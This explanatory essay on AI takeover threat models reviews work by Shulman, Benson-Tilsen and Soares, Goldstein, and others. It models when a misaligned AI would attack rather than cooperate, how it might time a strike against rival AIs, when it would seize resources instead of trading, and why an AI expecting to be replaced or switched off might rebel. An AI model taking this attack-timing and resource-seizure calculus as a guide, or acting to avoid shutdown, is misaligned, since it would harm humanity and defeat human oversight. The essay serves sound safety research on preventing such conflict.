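Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that this choice depends on how the AI values cooperation compared with a successful attack and a failed one. Write C, S and F for these three values, and p for the chance that an attack succeeds. The AI should attack only if

pS + (1 − p)F > C.

If success is worth 1, failure 0 and cooperation c, the AI attacks only if its probability of success, p, is greater than c.

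People would happily pay an AI that only wants to keep one museum in good repair, so cooperation might give it 0.95 of everything it could want. It should then attack only if it is more than 95% sure of winning. An AI that wants to turn as many galaxies as possible into paperclips gets almost nothing, by its own standards, from running one factory for us. If c, the share it gets by cooperating, is 0.001, a one-in-500 chance of winning would be enough reason to attack.

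Shulman concludes that the usual argument about very powerful AIs exaggerates the danger from AIs that could plausibly threaten humanity but couldn't be confident of success. A lower chance of success also weakens the motive to try. If the museum's AI had a 50% chance of taking over, it wouldn't try, so the risk of a takeover would be close to zero. This conclusion depends on c, however, and offers almost no reassurance about the paperclip-maker.

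Even a satiable goal gives little protection if the AI expects people to get rid of it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that companies have good reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is much less valuable than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. An AI that expects to lose everything next week has a c near 0, whatever its goal. Threatening it with punishment doesn't help, since people already plan to do the worst they can to it.

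### Choosing the moment

An AI that prefers attacking to cooperating still has to decide when to begin. Arbital's rule is "Do not strike until victory has become nearly certain", except when delay is itself dangerous. The AI should stop waiting once further delay would raise the risk of a competing superintelligence, or some other catastrophe, more than its chance of winning. An AI that wants as much matter as possible also loses a little by waiting, because distant galaxies move out of reach and stars burn their fuel.

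Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of success now, 80% after a month and 82% after two months if no rival appears. If there is also a 5% chance each month that a rival appears and makes success impossible, the overall chance of success is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 after one month and 0.82 × 0.95² = 0.74 after two.

| Monthly chance of a rival | Attack now | After one month | After two months | Best choice |
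| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 | Wait two months |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | Wait one month |
| 15% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | Attack now |

The AI should wait at least a month if the monthly risk is below 12.5%, but a second month only if it is below about 2.4%. The first month of waiting helps more here because the AI's chances improve quickly at first and then level off. According to Arbital, the chances of an AI with a very good model of the world might level off soon.

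Competition can also make an AI attack when it will probably lose. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 40% chance in six months, but a rival is 90% likely to move first. Waiting then gives it only a 4% chance (0.40 × 0.10), so it does better to attack now. Sotala imagines a world in which many developers build imperfect AIs and each AI suspects that a more capable one exists elsewhere. One after another they rebel, expecting to fail but seeing even less hope in waiting. People eventually contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage, which Sotala defines as at least ten million deaths. He adds that a rebellious AI may only be trying to gain enough independence to stop a stronger AI from taking over the world, rather than to take over itself.

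Rivals reduce the value of cooperation too. Suppose that each month for a year, the museum's AI faces a 5% risk that a rival will appear and destroy the museum. The chance that no such rival appears is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54%, which lowers the value of cooperation from 0.95 to about 0.51. If the AI had a 70% chance of taking over and could then stop every rival, it would now do better to attack. If people could stop the rival themselves, the AI would not have this reason to attack.

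### A model of trading and taking

An AI that needs something from people can trade for it or take it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, study this choice with a model that divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Resources include energy, matter, tools and techniques, and those allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. An action can use up resources, produce new ones or change the region's state. The agent scores each region's final state and chooses the strategy with the highest total.

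An agent that gives every state of a region the same score is indifferent to that region, but it may still act there to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a way of gathering resources that eventually returns whatever it uses, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. Every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if it offers a cheap lunch that doesn't interfere with the agent's other plans, and if the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.

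The result holds even if the agent cares mildly about the region where people live. Suppose the region's best and worst states differ by 10 points on the agent's scale, and the agent can score 100 elsewhere without using anything from the region. If the region's resources would let it score more than 110 elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes some of them.

The theorem does not specify how the agent gets the resources, and buying steel is one way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade and cooperate only while this yields more than force or other means would. Suppose an AI can buy 5 tons of steel a month, or seize the steelworks for a net gain of 30 tons, after which production stops because nobody else can run the plant. Buying yields more if the AI expects to need steel for more than six months. If its robots could run the plant just as well, it would get the 30 tons and the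 monthly 5, so seizing the plant would yield more however long it needed steel.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its model with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. It wants as many 1s as possible, and 1s in some regions count for more. If the region where people live counts for nothing, the agent burns all the bits there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip. If the region does count, the agent burns nearly all the 0s there or turns them into 1s. People who wanted to keep a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would be disappointed in both cases, so it isn't enough for an AI to care about our region unless it does so in roughly the way we do.

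Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence could take resources from both Earth and space, in reply to writers who expect it to leave us alone because space contains far more energy. Anyone claiming that it would spare Earth has to show that collecting our resources would use up more than it yielded. They doubt this, since a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million joules in plants and other living matter.

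That reply is convincing for an AI that has already won. The model is less useful for an AI that is still deciding whether to fight, because the agent in the model finds the best strategy without error and stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. Other agents appear only through the effects of the agent's actions on their regions, so the model doesn't show how two sides might threaten each other or come to trust each other's promises.

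### Why people and AIs might fight anyway

Threats and promises are the subject of Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, who considers AIs with roughly human-level power. He starts from the same bargaining model that applies to two AIs. If an AI has a probability p of winning, and war would destroy a fraction d of all resources, both sides do better with any deal that gives the AI a share between

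p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Goldstein thinks people and AIs may still fail to reach such a deal, partly because they could easily disagree about the AI's chance of winning a war. If war would destroy 20% of all resources, an AI that believes it would win half the time will want at least 40% of the total. People who give it a 10% chance will offer no more than 28%. Human armies can study earlier wars, but nobody has fought a war against AIs, and test scores are a poor guide to who would win. Many people may also assume that an AI will always be an obedient tool, in which case they would put their own chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

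The balance of power would also keep changing as AIs improved, making promises between people and AIs hard to trust, as it does between two AIs. Goldstein adds that people and AIs would often be bargaining over power itself. An AI that people allowed to improve itself a little would be a little harder to control by the next negotiation, and an AI that left people an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute. He compares this to Israel's conflict over the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground gave either side a military advantage. Sudden jumps in ability would be especially dangerous, because people and AIs might be able to adjust their terms if the change were gradual.

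If war did break out, both sides might prefer to limit it. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too. Human armies base this expectation on shared landmarks, such as a coastline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the line between nuclear and other weapons. AIs might have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres might be in human cities.

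### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about AIs of moderate power. They begin with a game in which people and AIs can attack each other or leave each other alone. If both stay peaceful, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had stayed peaceful.

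A legal right not to be switched off may not solve this. People would still own the AI's labour, and the right would only move some value from them to the AI. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI needs more than 1,000 units to prefer obedience to fighting, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer employing it to leaving it alone. A total of 5,000 units can satisfy both. A total of 3,999 can't, even though it makes a one-sided attack slightly less profitable. A contract never to attack also fails, because a successful attack would leave nobody to sue.

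Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies already can. AIs could then make many small trades with people, such as a cancer treatment for computing time. Courts can enforce bargains of that size, and each one leaves both sides better off. An attack would end all future trade, which gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. They compare this to the small fish that clean the teeth of larger predators. The predators could swallow the small fish but benefit more from the cleaning.

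In Salib and Goldstein's game, a reason to keep the peace has to be worth more than 2,000 to each side. Suppose trade brings each side 100 a year, with a 3% chance each year that it ends for some outside reason. Trade then adds about 3,333 on average, which makes peace worth 6,333, more than a surprise attack. If the yearly chance is 10%, trade adds only 1,000 and attacking is still worth more. Even when the chance is 3%, a side that expects an attack gains more by attacking too, since it would otherwise get nothing. Peace is then the better choice only if the other side is more than about 43% likely to keep it. Salib and Goldstein think law could help by giving everyone the same expectations.

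People would also need to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AIs became better than us at everything, because of comparative advantage. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour designing chips shouldn't spend an hour cleaning a laboratory if a person will do it for $60. But the AI might build a cleaning robot, or conclude that the land and energy supporting the cleaner would be more useful for making chips. Comparative advantage explains why owners gain by trading with each other, but not why an AI that could take everything should let people keep owning anything.

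Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us and face no risk in attacking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly expect trade to last only while the AI isn't much more powerful than all of humanity. Arbital goes further and includes keeping humans alive to trade with them in its list of strategies that are not plausibly useful for most goals. On all these accounts, a deal between AIs and people holds only while neither side can do better by breaking it. Trade could therefore prevent conflict for a time, but relying on it would be risky once AIs no longer depend on human labour.

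### Making cooperation more attractive

Shulman suggests that if we can't make AIs reliably safe, we could at least build ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* develops a version of this for current methods. Training might unintentionally make a model want high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could promise it a high score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. To find out how much reward is enough, they would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whatever easily provided thing it wants most. If it is indifferent between the two, the guaranteed reward is worth 99% as much to it as getting that thing for certain. If it also thinks the developers are 80% likely to keep their word, it should rebel only if its chance of success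 is above 79%.

Redwood Research acknowledges several weaknesses in the proposal. An AI might overestimate its chances of success, or become so capable that it really does have a 99% chance. It might also have an ambitious goal alongside the one that is easy to satisfy, and satisfying the easy one could leave it freer to pursue the other. Finding out what a model wants is also hard. In two trials, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having any preferences of its own.

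Designers could also try to make an AI value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. The proposal's defenders point out, in a discussion of risk-averse AIs published by Forethought, that such an agent can still maximise expected utility. How much this helps depends on how quickly the value levels off. If an AI's utility were the square root of its share of all resources, a 1% share would be worth 0.1 to it instead of 0.01, so it would still attack rather than accept that share if its chance of success were above 10%.

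For AIs that want more, Shulman suggests credibly committing to narrow the gap between what they would get by cooperating and what they would get by winning. Such a commitment is hard to make credible. Developers control most of what an AI sees, so it may doubt even the evidence that they kept earlier promises, and people could withdraw any rights they had granted. The offer might also have to be very large. An AI with a fully open-ended goal values a tenth of all future resources only a tenth as much as having them all, so offering it that share would deter it only while its chance of winning was below 10%. Goldstein would therefore also limit how fast AIs improve and measure their abilities better, so that each side could trust a deal for longer. However, ignoring such a limit would help some developers overtake those who obeyed it.

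Reducing the number of rival projects would give an AI less reason to rush into a desperate attack, but it might only postpone the attack. In the timing example, cutting the monthly risk of a rival from 15% to 5% makes the AI wait a month, which raises its chance of success from 70% to 80%. The delay helps people only if they use it to discover the AI's plans or improve their control over the AI.

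Fewer projects would also leave more power with whoever ran the remaining ones. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) opposes measures that reduce competition among AI providers, arguing that a future controlled by a small unelected group would be bad even if people were well off. It accepts some safety restrictions but argues that they should address specific, measurable risks. The risk from a superintelligence that is secretly waiting for better odds would be hard to measure.
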